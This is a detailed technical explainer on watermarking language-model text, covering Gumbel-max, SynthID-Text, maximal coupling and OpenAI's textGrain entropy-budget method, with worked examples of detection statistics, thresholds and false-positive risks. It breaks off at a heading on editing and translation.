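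The handicap is exactly the right size. Write u for the number that "warm" gets and v for the number that "quiet" gets. "Warm" wins when v^(1/0.3) is less than u^(1/0.7), which is the same as v being less than u^(3/7). As v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is u^(3/7). Averaging over all values of u gives

∫₀¹ u^(3/7) du = 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7,

the probability that the model gave "warm" in the first place. The result holds for any number of tokens and any probabilities. When all the candidates are equally likely the handicaps cancel out, and the program simply takes the token with the highest number. Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, used this special case to explain the idea.

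The detector doesn't have the probabilities, so it can't recompute the handicaps. Instead, it adds up log(1/(1 − U)) over the tokens of the passage, which gives higher scores to numbers close to 1. With natural logarithms, unmarked text averages 1 per token. In watermarked text, the average is higher when the next token is harder to predict. It is about 2.4 for "The evening was" and only 1.1 for "The capital of France is".

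Aaronson proved a bound on how much text the detector needs. The number of tokens grows with one over the square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy can quadruple the length required. But the length grows only with the logarithm of one over the permitted error, so going from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 doubles it. OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

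The weakness of Gumbel-max is that it is deterministic once the key is fixed. The key and the last few tokens determine the numbers, the prompt and the text so far determine the probabilities, and together they determine each next token. A user who sent the same prompt twice would get the same answer, word for word. Being unbiased doesn't prevent this, because the guarantee concerns an average over many keys and a company may use the same key for a long time.

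Something similar can happen within a single answer. If the same window of tokens recurs, the same numbers favor the same continuation, and the text can fall into a loop. One remedy, repeated context masking, switches off the watermark wherever the current window has already appeared. Dathathri and colleagues treat Gumbel-max with masking as preserving text quality, whereas Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, found its output more repetitive and of lower quality than that of other watermarks. To add variety, Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices, which weakens the signal.

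### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini, and Anthropic's watermark for Claude builds on it. Aaronson considers SynthID-Text very similar to his own proposal, but it keeps some real randomness at every step. SynthID-Text hashes the key with the last four tokens and chooses the next token by a knockout tournament.

In each round, the key gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. With two rounds, a tournament goes as follows:

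1. The program draws four candidates from the model's distribution by ordinary sampling. The same token may come up more than once.
2. It pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
3. The two winners meet in the final, where the second-round scores decide in the same way. The winner becomes the next token.

The table gives invented scores for the six continuations of "The evening was".

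| Token | Original probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Probability after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.258 |
| quiet | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |
| long | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 0.316 |
| cold | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.105 |
| still | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.105 |
| clear | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.129 |

If the four candidates are "warm", "quiet", "quiet" and "still", "warm" beats the first "quiet" by 1 to 0. The second "quiet" and "still" tie at 0, and "still" wins the coin toss. In the final, "still" beats "warm" by 1 to 0, so the text continues "The evening was still". Another run with the same key might draw other candidates and produce a different word. "Long" is now the most likely result because it scores 1 in both rounds.

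The last column follows from a formula for the effect of one round:

new P(w) = P(w) × (1 + g(w) − S),

where g(w) is the token's score and S is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. In the first round S is 0.5, so the round multiplies "warm" by 1.5 and "quiet" by 0.5. A round therefore resembles a red-green list with a fresh half of the vocabulary on the green side, but with a nudge that adapts to the distribution.

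This nudge is unbiased. A token with probability p fills both places in a match with probability p², and then it is certain to win. It fills only one place with probability 2p(1 − p), and across all keys it wins half of those matches, because either token is equally likely to have the better score. Its total chance of winning is therefore p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. Matches with three competitors would be biased. If two words had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, such matches would lower the likelier word's probability to about 0.68 on average. Dathathri and colleagues offer them as an option for anyone who wants a stronger signal and accepts some loss of quality.

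The tournament generally had 30 rounds. Running it literally would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can instead apply the formula to the whole probability distribution once per round. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the watermark raised the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

The detector looks up each token's scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text averages higher. In the example, "long" would contribute two 1s, while "still" would contribute a 0 and a 1, which average 0.5 and so are no evidence of a watermark. More rounds give the detector more scores to average, but each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than Gumbel-max for texts of equal length, and the advantage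 was greatest where entropy was low.

### The Gemini experiment

Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment on Gemini to find out whether users would notice a watermark. They sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to the same model without the watermark, then analysed about 20 million responses, which users could rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

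This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make a typical answer worse. Random assignment rules out easier questions as the explanation for the watermarked model's ratings, and few watermark studies involve real users. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, and the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of variety, because a user rating one answer can't see how much a second would have differed.

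Dathathri and colleagues do report such a loss. They combined the tournament with repeated context masking so that every complete answer keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. But this guarantee applies only to single answers. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same key and window, so they tend to be more alike than unwatermarked answers would be. SynthID-Text still kept more variety than Gumbel-max for a given level of detectability.

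### Maximal coupling

Xie and colleagues returned to red-green lists and removed the bias with a maximal coupling. A coupling links two random choices without changing the odds of either, and a maximal coupling makes them agree as often as possible. Here the two choices are a draw from the model's own distribution and a draw from the green tokens alone.

The key supplies a green list and a number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than P(green), the total probability the model gives to green tokens, the program samples from the green tokens. Otherwise it samples from the red ones. Within the chosen list, it picks a token with ordinary randomness, in proportion to the model's probabilities. For example, if "quiet", "long" and "clear" are green after "The evening was", P(green) is 0.5. If the key's number is 0.41, the program samples from the green list, where "quiet" has a probability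 of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Across keys, the program uses the green list exactly as often as the model would have picked a green token without the watermark, so every token keeps its original probability.

Counting green tokens would no longer work, because watermarked text has no more of them than unmarked text. A detector instead checks the extra number, which is always low when the watermark produces a green token. At steps like this one, it averages 0.25 for green tokens, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Li and Weijie Su worked on both this method and textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee list maximal coupling among the work that textGrain builds on.

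### Signal, probabilities and variety

*TextSeal2* includes a proof that no unbiased watermark can gain more evidence from a token, on average, than the entropy it removes from the choice. The choice of the next word after "The evening was" has 2.5 bits of entropy. Gumbel-max removes all of it, which allows a strong signal but leaves no variety once the key is fixed. Maximal coupling with the green list above removes only one bit, because the key decides only between green and red. This leaves 1.5 bits for variety but limits the evidence to one bit on average. The limit doesn't apply to a red-green list with a nudge, which is biased, but the nudge lowers text quality.

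It is therefore hard to combine a strong signal, unchanged probabilities and varied answers, and an operator has to decide how much variety to give up. Earlier methods made that decision awkward. Their settings, such as the number of tournament rounds, control the strength of the signal but, as Li told 樊, don't directly show how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses up. The same 30 rounds use up far more randomness after "The evening was" than after "The capital of France is", where the model has little randomness to begin with.

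## How textGrain steers word choice

textGrain turns that decision into a single setting. The operator chooses a number β between 0 and 1, the entropy budget, which caps the share of the model's randomness that the watermark may use up on average. For every token, the program then works out how far it can tilt the choice without going over the cap.

An unbiased watermark still needs such a cap. Gumbel-max, for example, is unbiased but leaves no variety once the key is fixed. Weijie Su, the technical report's corresponding author, spent years as an outside statistician working out how best to detect Gumbel-max watermarks before joining OpenAI in May 2026, according to 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report.

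### One token, step by step

The technical report has a worked example in which the text so far is "The morning was". The model gives "warm" a probability of 0.30, "cold" 0.25, "mild" 0.15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 0.10 each. textGrain chooses among them in five steps:

1. It hashes the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into B blocks. The example has three: "warm" and "calm", "cold" and "sunny", "mild" and "bright". Adding up the words in each gives block probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.
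2. It sets up a table with a row for each block and m columns, and puts a keyed random score in every cell. The columns don't stand for words. They are m equally likely settings of the watermark, each of which will favor different blocks.
3. It divides each block's probability among the columns, putting more of it in cells with high scores, as far as the budget allows.
4. It uses the key to pick one column. In the example, this column gives the three blocks new probabilities of 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
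5. It draws a block at random with these probabilities, and then a word from that block in the model's own proportions. In the example, the result is "cold".

The table shows what the column does to each word.

| Word | Block | Original probability | Probability in the chosen column |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| calm | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cold | 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| sunny | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
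| mild | 3 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| bright | 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The probability of "cold" has almost doubled, and that of "warm" has fallen to a tenth of what it was. The watermark only affects which block is chosen, so the relative probabilities within each block stay the same, and "warm" is still three times as likely as "calm".

The first four steps depend only on the key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities, so they give the same result if a user repeats the prompt and the answer reaches the same point. The fifth step uses fresh randomness, so although "cold" would again be the most likely word, the sentence would continue with another word about half the time.

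The scores follow the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided curve that gives Gumbel-max its name. textGrain shifts and scales them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Very high scores are much more common than very low ones, with about 4% above 2 and less than 0.1% below −2.

### Sharing out the probability

The third step is an optimal transport problem, which involves shipping goods from suppliers to customers for the highest total profit. Suppose three farms have 40, 35 and 25 crates of apples, and two markets take 50 crates each. The profit on each crate depends on its farm and its market. A transport plan lists how many crates each farm sends to each market, and the optimal plan is the most profitable one that ships every crate and gives each market exactly 50.

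In textGrain, the farms correspond to the blocks, the markets to the columns, a crate to one hundredth of probability, and the profit to the score. Li similarly told 樊 that the watermark uses a mathematical method for allocating resources to allocate the probabilities of words.

Write P(b) for the probability of block b, G(b, j) for the score of block b in column j, and π(b, j) for the probability that the plan puts in that cell. In the version that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee give, the program looks for the plan with the largest value of

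Σ π(b, j) × G(b, j),

where the sum runs over all cells, under three conditions:

- Each row adds up to its block's probability, P(b).
- Each column adds up to 1/m.
- The plan stays within the entropy budget.

The row and column totals are the "marginals" of the table, and the first two conditions keep them fixed. If the example has only two columns, they are enough to work out the whole plan from the column that the key picked:

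| Block | Column 1 (picked) | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, calm | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.40 |
| cold, sunny | 0.345 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| mild, bright | 0.135 | 0.115 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

Dividing the entries of column 1 by their total of 0.5 gives the 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27 from before. In column 2, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.01 and 0.23. If the key had picked this column, "warm" would have been the most likely choice and "cold" would have had almost no chance. Any probability a block gains in one column is lost in the other.

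The program finds the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm. It starts with a table whose entries are larger where the scores are higher. It then rescales the rows to the right totals, then the columns, and repeats this until both fit, because correcting one disturbs the other. It also adjusts how strongly the scores count as it goes, so that the randomness used up comes close to the budget.

textGrain groups tokens into blocks to reduce computation, because it has to repeat these steps for every token the model generates. One round of rescaling takes a number of operations proportional to B × m, the number of cells in the table. With 20 blocks and 20 columns (invented numbers), the table has 400 cells, but with a row for each of the well over 100,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary, it would have more than two million. According to 机器之心, the program can also stack the tables for several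 positions and solve them together.

The transport approach predates textGrain. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) used it in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* to design unbiased watermarks for text with little entropy, such as program code. They also prove that Gumbel-max is a limiting case of their framework when the scores follow the Gumbel distribution. The entropy budget is textGrain's addition.

### Two words and two columns

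Li's weather example is small enough to work through by hand. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" from 50% to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. In textGrain's terms, each word has its own block and there are two columns. The table shows the plan, with invented scores in brackets.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.35 (score 1.6) | 0.15 (score 0.5) | 0.5 |
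| cold | 0.15 (score −0.2) | 0.35 (score 0.1) | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

If the key picks column 1, "warm" has a probability of 0.35/0.5, or 70%. If it picks column 2, "warm" has 30%.

"Warm" has the higher score in both columns, but the plan favors it in only one because its row has to add up to 0.5. Its lead over "cold" is 1.8 in column 1 and 0.4 in column 2, so the plan favors "warm" in column 1, where the lead is larger, and "cold" in column 2, even though "cold" scores lower there. The average score under this plan is 0.64, compared with 0.50 if both words were equally likely in both columns and 0.36 with the opposite tilt.

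An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. The watermark therefore removes 0.12 bits, or 12% of the randomness, so the 70/30 choice fits a budget of β = 0.12. A user who asked for the weather ten times would get the favored word about seven times, compared with all ten under Gumbel-max.

### Why the averages come out right

The 50/50 average in this example isn't a coincidence of its symmetry. For a word w in block b, the probability in column j is

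Q(w | j) = m × π(b, j) × P(w) / P(b).

The factor m × π(b, j) is the block's new probability, and P(w) / P(b) is the word's unchanged share of its block. All m columns are equally likely, so the average over them is

(1/m) × Σ Q(w | j) = P(w) / P(b) × Σ π(b, j),

where both sums run over the columns. The last sum is the total of row b, which the first condition fixes at P(b). The two P(b) cancel and leave P(w), the model's original probability.

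In the "morning" example, "cold" has a probability of 0.493 in column 1 and 0.007 in column 2, which average 0.25.

The proof doesn't use the scores or the budget, so it holds even for a badly chosen plan, as long as the row totals are right. Raising β therefore strengthens the watermark without biasing it, whereas raising δ in a red-green list strengthens the watermark but also adds bias. If the solver stopped too early, it could leave small errors in the row totals that cause a small bias, which a few more rounds of rescaling would shrink.

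The average is over columns for one context, and in that context a fixed key always gives the same column. In a long text, however, the context keeps changing, and the column changes with it. A reader of many pages shouldn't notice "cold" appearing unusually often, because the next time the word is a candidate, the column may well make it less likely to be chosen.

### What the budget measures

To apply the third condition, the program needs a measure of how strongly a plan ties the words to the key. If there were no tie at all, every block would split evenly among the columns, with P(b)/m in each cell. textGrain measures how far the plan departs from this even split by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

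D(π) = Σ π(b, j) × log( π(b, j) / (P(b)/m) ).

The divergence is zero for the even split and positive for every other plan. The budget condition is

D(π) ≤ β × H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

It may not be obvious why this divergence should have anything to do with lost randomness. Write q(b | j) for the probability of block b in column j, which is m × π(b, j). The divergence then becomes

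D(π) = (1/m) × Σ q(b | j) × log( q(b | j) / P(b) ).

The logarithm of the fraction is log q(b | j) minus log P(b), so the sum splits in two. The part with log q(b | j) is minus the average entropy of the columns. In the other part, the probabilities q(b | j) average out to P(b) across the columns, which leaves the entropy of the original block probabilities. Therefore

D(π) = entropy of the blocks before the watermark − average entropy of the blocks once the column is known.

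On average, the watermark removes exactly this much randomness. The result carries over from blocks to words because the watermark doesn't change the draw inside each block or how often each block comes up. Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the word and the column, which is how much someone learns about the word from knowing the column.

For Li's two words, the formula gives

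0.7 × log₂(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.15/0.25) = 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12 bits,

the same 0.12 bits as the fall from 1 bit to 0.88.

The "morning" example shows that the budget limits the average loss of entropy. The six words have an entropy of 2.43 bits. Column 1 reduces it by 0.47 bits to 1.96, and column 2 by 0.72 bits to 1.70. The average loss is 0.60 bits, about a quarter of the total, so this two-column plan would need a β of about 0.25. But a key that picked column 2 would use up nearly 30% of the randomness at this position. According to 机器之心, the technical report itself stresses that a budget of 25% doesn't guarantee a loss of 25% for each key at each position.

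A column can even add randomness. If one word has a probability of 0.8 and another has 0.2, a column that tilts toward the second brings their probabilities closer together. Other columns then have to compensate.

### From β = 0 to β = 1

At β = 0, the only plan within budget is the even split. Every column of that plan gives the model's original probabilities, so the text carries no watermark. The table shows what happens as β rises in Li's example. Its last column gives the chance that two answers to the same prompt differ at this word.

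| β | Favored word | Other word | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.28 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.53 | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A small tilt toward the favored word removes little randomness. Raising its probability from 50% to 60% removes 3% of the randomness of an even split, while raising it from 90% to 100% removes 47%. This is a good argument for keeping the tilt small, because a watermark can visibly change the statistics of a long text while leaving most of the variety.

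Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe β = 1 as generation that depends fully on the key. That is true for Li's two words, but in general textGrain's output doesn't depend fully on the key, because the draw inside a block stays random. In the "morning" example, the choice between the three blocks accounts for 1.56 of the 2.43 bits of entropy, so the key can determine at most about 64% of the total, however large the budget is. Having few columns lowers this limit further, since a choice between two columns can account for at most 1 bit.

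Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that a larger budget makes the watermark easier to detect, but that this benefit also levels off. Beyond that point, the number of columns and the model's uncertainty about the word limit the detector.

### When only one word fits

If the model gives one token a probability of 1, H(P) and the budget are both zero. A larger budget would not help, because the program has no other token to move probability to.

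When a word is nearly certain, there is still a little room to steer the choice. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" had a probability of 0.98. Suppose there are two columns, with "Paris" in one block and "located" and "the" in another. The most extreme plan puts the second block's entire 0.02 into one column, so "Paris" has a probability of 0.96 in that column and 1 in the other. Even this plan uses only 0.02 bits, a sixth of what the gentle 70/30 tilt used in the weather example.

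The cap adapts to such steps automatically because it is a share of the entropy. With β = 0.12, the watermark can use up to 0.3 bits after "The evening was", where the entropy is 2.5 bits, but only 0.02 bits after "The capital of France is". The food safety watermark mentioned earlier needs a separate threshold to handle such steps.

Steps where the next token is nearly certain are common. Tsur and colleagues report on a conference poster that a single token has a probability above 0.5 in over 90% of next-token distributions. Some of these steps can still contribute to a watermark, since a top token with a probability of 0.55 leaves far more room for alternatives than one with 0.98. But the finding suggests that much of a watermark's signal has to come from a minority of the words.

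### How many blocks and columns

The operator also has to choose B and m. The watermark treats words in the same block identically, so a step adds nothing to it if all the likely candidates are in one block. When the program assigns words to blocks independently and evenly, any two words share a block with probability 1/B. With two blocks, "warm" and "cold" would share a block half the time, and with 20 blocks, one time in 20.

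More columns help with rare words. Since a column holds only 1/m of the probability, a plan can raise a block's probability at most m-fold. In the "Paris" example, two columns could raise the second block from 0.02 to 0.04. Ten could raise it to 0.2. With 50 columns, each holds exactly 0.02, so the block could fill a whole column. If the key picked that column, the sentence would be certain to continue with "located" or "the", and in the other 49 it would always continue with "Paris". (This would take a very large budget. It wouldn't make the alternatives any more frequent overall, as they would still come up in two cases out of 100.)

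Going beyond 50 columns would gain little here. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derive a general rule that, for generous budgets, extra columns make the watermark easier to detect until m is about one over the chance that the model picks something other than its most likely word. For "Paris" that chance is 0.02, which gives 50 columns. For more evenly balanced choices, a handful is enough. Every extra column also enlarges the table that the program has to solve before each token.

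### Other languages

textGrain changes only how a program samples from the model's probabilities and leaves the training of the model alone. In principle it therefore works in any language, as Li told 樊. But Li also warned that settings tuned on English can't simply carry over to Chinese, because the vocabulary, the habits of the language and its statistics are different. The entropy budget is among the settings that need retuning.

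β is a share of the entropy, so the watermark has less to use when entropy is lower. Suppose the average token has 1.5 bits of entropy in one language and 1 bit in another. With β = 0.12, the watermark can use 0.18 bits per token in the first and 0.12 in the second, so a passage with the same number of tokens contains a third less signal. The operator can raise β to compensate, but this reduces variety.

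How a language splits into tokens matters too. If a long Finnish word takes five tokens, the model may have an open choice at the first but very little at the rest, which only complete the stem and add the endings grammar requires. A 200-token passage in Finnish would then contain fewer real choices than one in English. Li's warning was about Chinese, and it isn't clear how large the differences are among European languages.

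### What the detector can rebuild

As in the earlier designs, the detector hashes the key with the preceding tokens. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, it uses the result to rebuild the blocks, the table of scores and the column number at each position. It then finds the block that contains the written word and looks up that block's score in the column. For "cold" in the "morning" example, this is the score in the second row of column 1. The detector doesn't need the transport plan, which it can't recompute because the plan depends on the model's probabilities.

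If a person or an unwatermarked model wrote the text, each word has no connection to its column, so the scores average about 0 over many positions. In watermarked text, the transport plan has moved probability toward high-scoring cells, so the average should be above 0.

To rebuild the scores, the detector must split the text into the same tokens as the generator, hash the same number of preceding tokens and use the same numbers of blocks and columns. It doesn't need to know β, so OpenAI could set a different budget for each language or product without changing how the scores are rebuilt. OpenAI can publish the program, as Rijo reports it plans to, because nobody can rebuild the blocks, scores and columns behind ChatGPT's answers without the key.

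## How the detector tests a passage

Detection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the passage has nothing to do with OpenAI's key. The detector calculates the probability that such a passage would fit the key at least as well as this one does, and reports a watermark if that probability is low enough.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 article about a rival watermark, uses coin tosses as an illustration. A program generates a series of heads and tails from a secret number. If 12 tosses match the series exactly, either they came from that program or a fair coin happened to land that way, a 1 in 4,096 chance. textGrain never gives such a clean match, because it leaves part of every choice to ordinary randomness. Its detector therefore measures how well each word fits the key and adds up the results.

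### From a word to a number between 0 and 1

Once the detector has rebuilt the blocks, scores and column at a position, it looks up the score of the block that contains the written word. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, it then converts this score into a number Y, the share of all possible keyed scores that are lower. For a raw Gumbel score z, that share is

Y = exp(−exp(−z)).

textGrain's scores are shifted and scaled to average 0, so the conversion first undoes this with z = 0.577 + 1.283 × score. The four invented scores from Li's weather example become:

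| Word and column | Score | Y | −log(1 − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, column 1 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| warm, column 2 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| cold, column 2 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| cold, column 1 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

If the text has "warm" where the key picked column 1, Y is 0.93, meaning that only 7% of keyed scores are higher.

In unmarked text, looking up a word's score is like drawing one at random, so Y is uniform, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. High values are more common in marked text, but one high value proves very little, since unmarked text also produces a Y of 0.93 or more at about one position in 14.

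### Adding up the evidence

The technical report's detector combines the values into a single statistic,

T = −Σ log(1 − Yₜ),

where the sum runs over the scored tokens and the logarithm is natural. This is the same formula that the Gumbel-max detector uses. It gives extra weight to values near 1: a Y of 0.5 adds 0.69, a Y of 0.9 adds 2.3 and a Y of 0.99 adds 4.6.

The quantity 1 − Y is a p-value, the chance that an unmarked token would score at least as high. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee point out that twice T is the statistic in Fisher's method, a long-established way of combining p-values from separate experiments, which here are the individual tokens.

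For unmarked text, the distribution of T follows from the uniform distribution of Y. The average of one term is

∫₀¹ −log(1 − y) dy = 1.

A term exceeds x when Y exceeds 1 − e^(−x), and the probability of this is e^(−x). Each term therefore follows the exponential distribution, and the sum of n independent terms follows the gamma distribution with shape n. The sum has an average of n and a standard deviation of √n.

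Designers can calculate the detector's threshold mathematically, without the samples of human writing that a style-based classifier needs. Scores for human writing follow the same gamma distribution whether the writer is a native speaker, a learner or a poet, as long as the writer didn't take words from marked text.

Each marked word provides little evidence. In Li's example, where the key tilts an even choice between two words to 70/30, the term averages about 1.15 over all the scores the key could produce, compared with 1 in unmarked text. Even if the key fully determined the choice, the average would rise only to about 1.37.

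### Setting the threshold

To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector's threshold is set at the value of T that 1% of unmarked passages exceed. For 200 tokens this is about 234, an average of 1.17 per token. For 400 tokens it is about 448, an average of 1.12.

| Scored tokens | T must exceed | Average per token | Detection rate if marked text averages 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.9 | 1.36 | 23% |
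| 100 | 124.7 | 1.25 | 47% |
| 200 | 234.4 | 1.17 | 80% |
| 400 | 448.0 | 1.12 | 98% |

The required average falls in longer passages because randomly high and low token scores increasingly cancel out. The standard deviation of T grows only with √n, so the average per token typically differs from 1 by 0.07 in 200 tokens and by 0.05 in 400. The watermark's effect doesn't cancel out, because it shifts every average in the same direction.

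The last column is a rough calculation that assumes all marked passages have the same underlying average. At an average of 1.24 per token, a typical marked passage of 100 tokens has a T of 124, just below the threshold, so the detector misses slightly more than half of such passages. At 400 tokens, a typical T is 496, well above the threshold of 448.

The detector OpenAI uses may not work exactly like this. OpenAI could give some tokens more weight or choose a different threshold without changing the watermark. Li told 樊 that combining several signals, including statistical features of AI writing, is one way to improve detection. This might catch more marked passages, but using features of style would again risk flagging people who happen to write like a machine, and OpenAI could no longer use the gamma distribution to set the threshold.

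### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested detection on passages of different lengths and subjects, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that in psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI called the rates "substantially lower" for subjects with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics. It presented results in a chart, but the text of its announcement gives no percentages for mathematics.

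Doubling the length improves detection, but by less than the simple calculation predicts. An average of 1.24 per token gives the 80% detection rate at 200 tokens, but it predicts 98% at 400. One likely reason for the gap is that the average varies between passages. Some psychology texts consist largely of definitions, names of tests and standard phrases, and their average may be close to 1.1. The detector would often miss such a text at either length, but would already catch a more freely written one at 200 tokens.

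The detection rate also isn't always 95%. In OpenAI's test of editing, it was 92% for 400-token passages before any words were changed, according to 樊. That account doesn't give the subjects or number of passages, so the difference could come from the mix of texts or from chance.

All of these rates are for unedited text, the easiest case. OpenAI warned that strong results under ideal conditions do "not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

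### Mathematics and other predictable text

Mathematics has many low-entropy steps. After "3 + 4 =", a model will almost always write "7", regardless of the key. The detector still scores the "7", but this score is close to a random draw and averages about 1, as in unmarked text.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derive how the signal depends on the model's uncertainty. For a fixed number of columns, the gap between the average term in marked and unmarked text is proportional, up to constant factors, to

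√(Δ × min(Δ, βH)),

where Δ is one minus the probability of the most likely token, H is the entropy in natural-log units and β is the entropy budget. With β = 0.12, the formula gives 0.39 for "The evening was" and 0.016 for "The capital of France is". Only the rough ratio matters, because of the unknown constants. The open choice leaves over 20 times the signal of the near-certain one, although it has only about 15 times the entropy.

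Length can make up for a weak signal, but at a high price. Suppose half the tokens in a mathematics passage are forced and the rest are as informative as those in psychology, so that the average falls from 1.24 to 1.12. At 200 tokens, the detection rate would fall from about 80% to about 25%. At 400 tokens it would be about 50%, and the passage would need about 800 tokens to get back to 80%. (These are illustrations and not estimates of OpenAI's results for mathematics.)

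A student's proof or a page of worked equations may test negative even if ChatGPT wrote all of it. 樊 advises caution in using watermark detection on mathematical derivations and on short texts of any kind.

Detection depends on the model's temperature setting as well as the passage's subject. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes experiments with three open-source models at four temperatures. Watermark signals tended to be weaker at low temperatures, where the next-token distributions had less entropy. The experiments didn't test textGrain, but its signal also depends on entropy. If a company turns on the watermark in OpenAI's API and uses a model that lets it lower the temperature to get more predictable answers, it should expect lower detection rates than OpenAI's.

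### Code from Codex

Program code is an especially difficult case, as Tsur and colleagues note in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*. Few tokens can sensibly follow "for i in range(", and a person writing the same loop would probably choose the same ones. Brackets have to close, variables have to keep their names, and library calls have to be spelled correctly. New names, comments and the order of some steps allow more choice.

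Code is also repetitive. textGrain's detector skips repeated contexts, as explained below, so it scores fewer tokens in a program with many similar lines than in less repetitive text of the same length.

The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, so weak detection is less of a legal problem in code than in prose. But code can also make the watermark in the surrounding prose harder to detect. If a Codex answer has 100 tokens of explanation with an average score of 1.24 per token, and 300 tokens of code with an average of 1, the detector would catch about 12% of such answers by testing the whole answer, but nearly half by testing the explanation alone. Anyone checking a Codex answer should therefore separate the explanation from the code, and decide to do so before seeing a result, because trying several excerpts until one tests positive would raise the false positive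 rate.

### How far the 1% holds

OpenAI's threshold produces the target rate of 1% if the terms of T are independent in unmarked text. Repetition can make them dependent, as it can for red-green lists.

Scoring repeated text can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose an unmarked passage of 200 tokens consists of one 100-token paragraph pasted in twice. If the detector scored both copies and used the usual threshold of 234, the false positive rate would be about 5% instead of 1%. If the passage were a 50-token notice pasted in four times, the rate would be about 12%.

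textGrain's official implementation avoids this by scoring only the first occurrence of each context window, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe. The second copy of a paragraph then adds almost nothing, and the detector has to set its threshold for the number of tokens it actually scored. For example, a 200-token passage with 40 repeated contexts has 160 scored tokens and needs an average of 1.19 instead of 1.17. This protects against false positives at the cost of some detection. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's own guarantees assume fresh random numbers at every scored position, and they leave the extension to repeated contexts open.

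Skipping repeats within a passage doesn't help with phrases that recur in many documents. The 1% is an average over the keys OpenAI might have chosen, but OpenAI may use one key for a long time. A standard phrase gets the same scores under that key wherever it appears.

Thousands of landlords might copy the same 60-token clause into their letters. The clause's terms should add up to about 60, but roughly one clause in 100 would reach 80 or more by luck. If this one reaches 80, a 200-token letter that contains it starts with a surplus of 20 and has about an 11% chance of being a false positive. Other letters have a slightly lower risk if their standard clauses scored below average, so the overall rate can still be 1%. But the errors fall repeatedly on people who use the same template, and a second letter with the same clause isn't independent confirmation of the first result.

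A famous 200-token extract from a speech gets the same result every time under a given key, so about one such extract in 100 would always test positive. OpenAI could reduce the problem by running common templates and well-known texts through the detector in advance and excluding those that score too high. A different kind of error occurs when a journalist's article quotes two long paragraphs of marked ChatGPT text, because the detector may correctly find the watermark even though the journalist wrote the rest.

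The 1% false positive rate also applies only to a single test. If an examiner splits an unmarked thesis into 20 sections and tests each one, the chance of at least one false positive is about 18%. A stricter threshold for each section would fix this, but the detector would miss more marked text. Mistral used a 0.1% target in its comparison of watermarks, a tenth of OpenAI's. At that rate, T has to exceed about 247 for 200 tokens, and a detector that caught 80% of marked passages at the 1% threshold would catch only a little over half.

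## What editing, translation and mixing do to the signal

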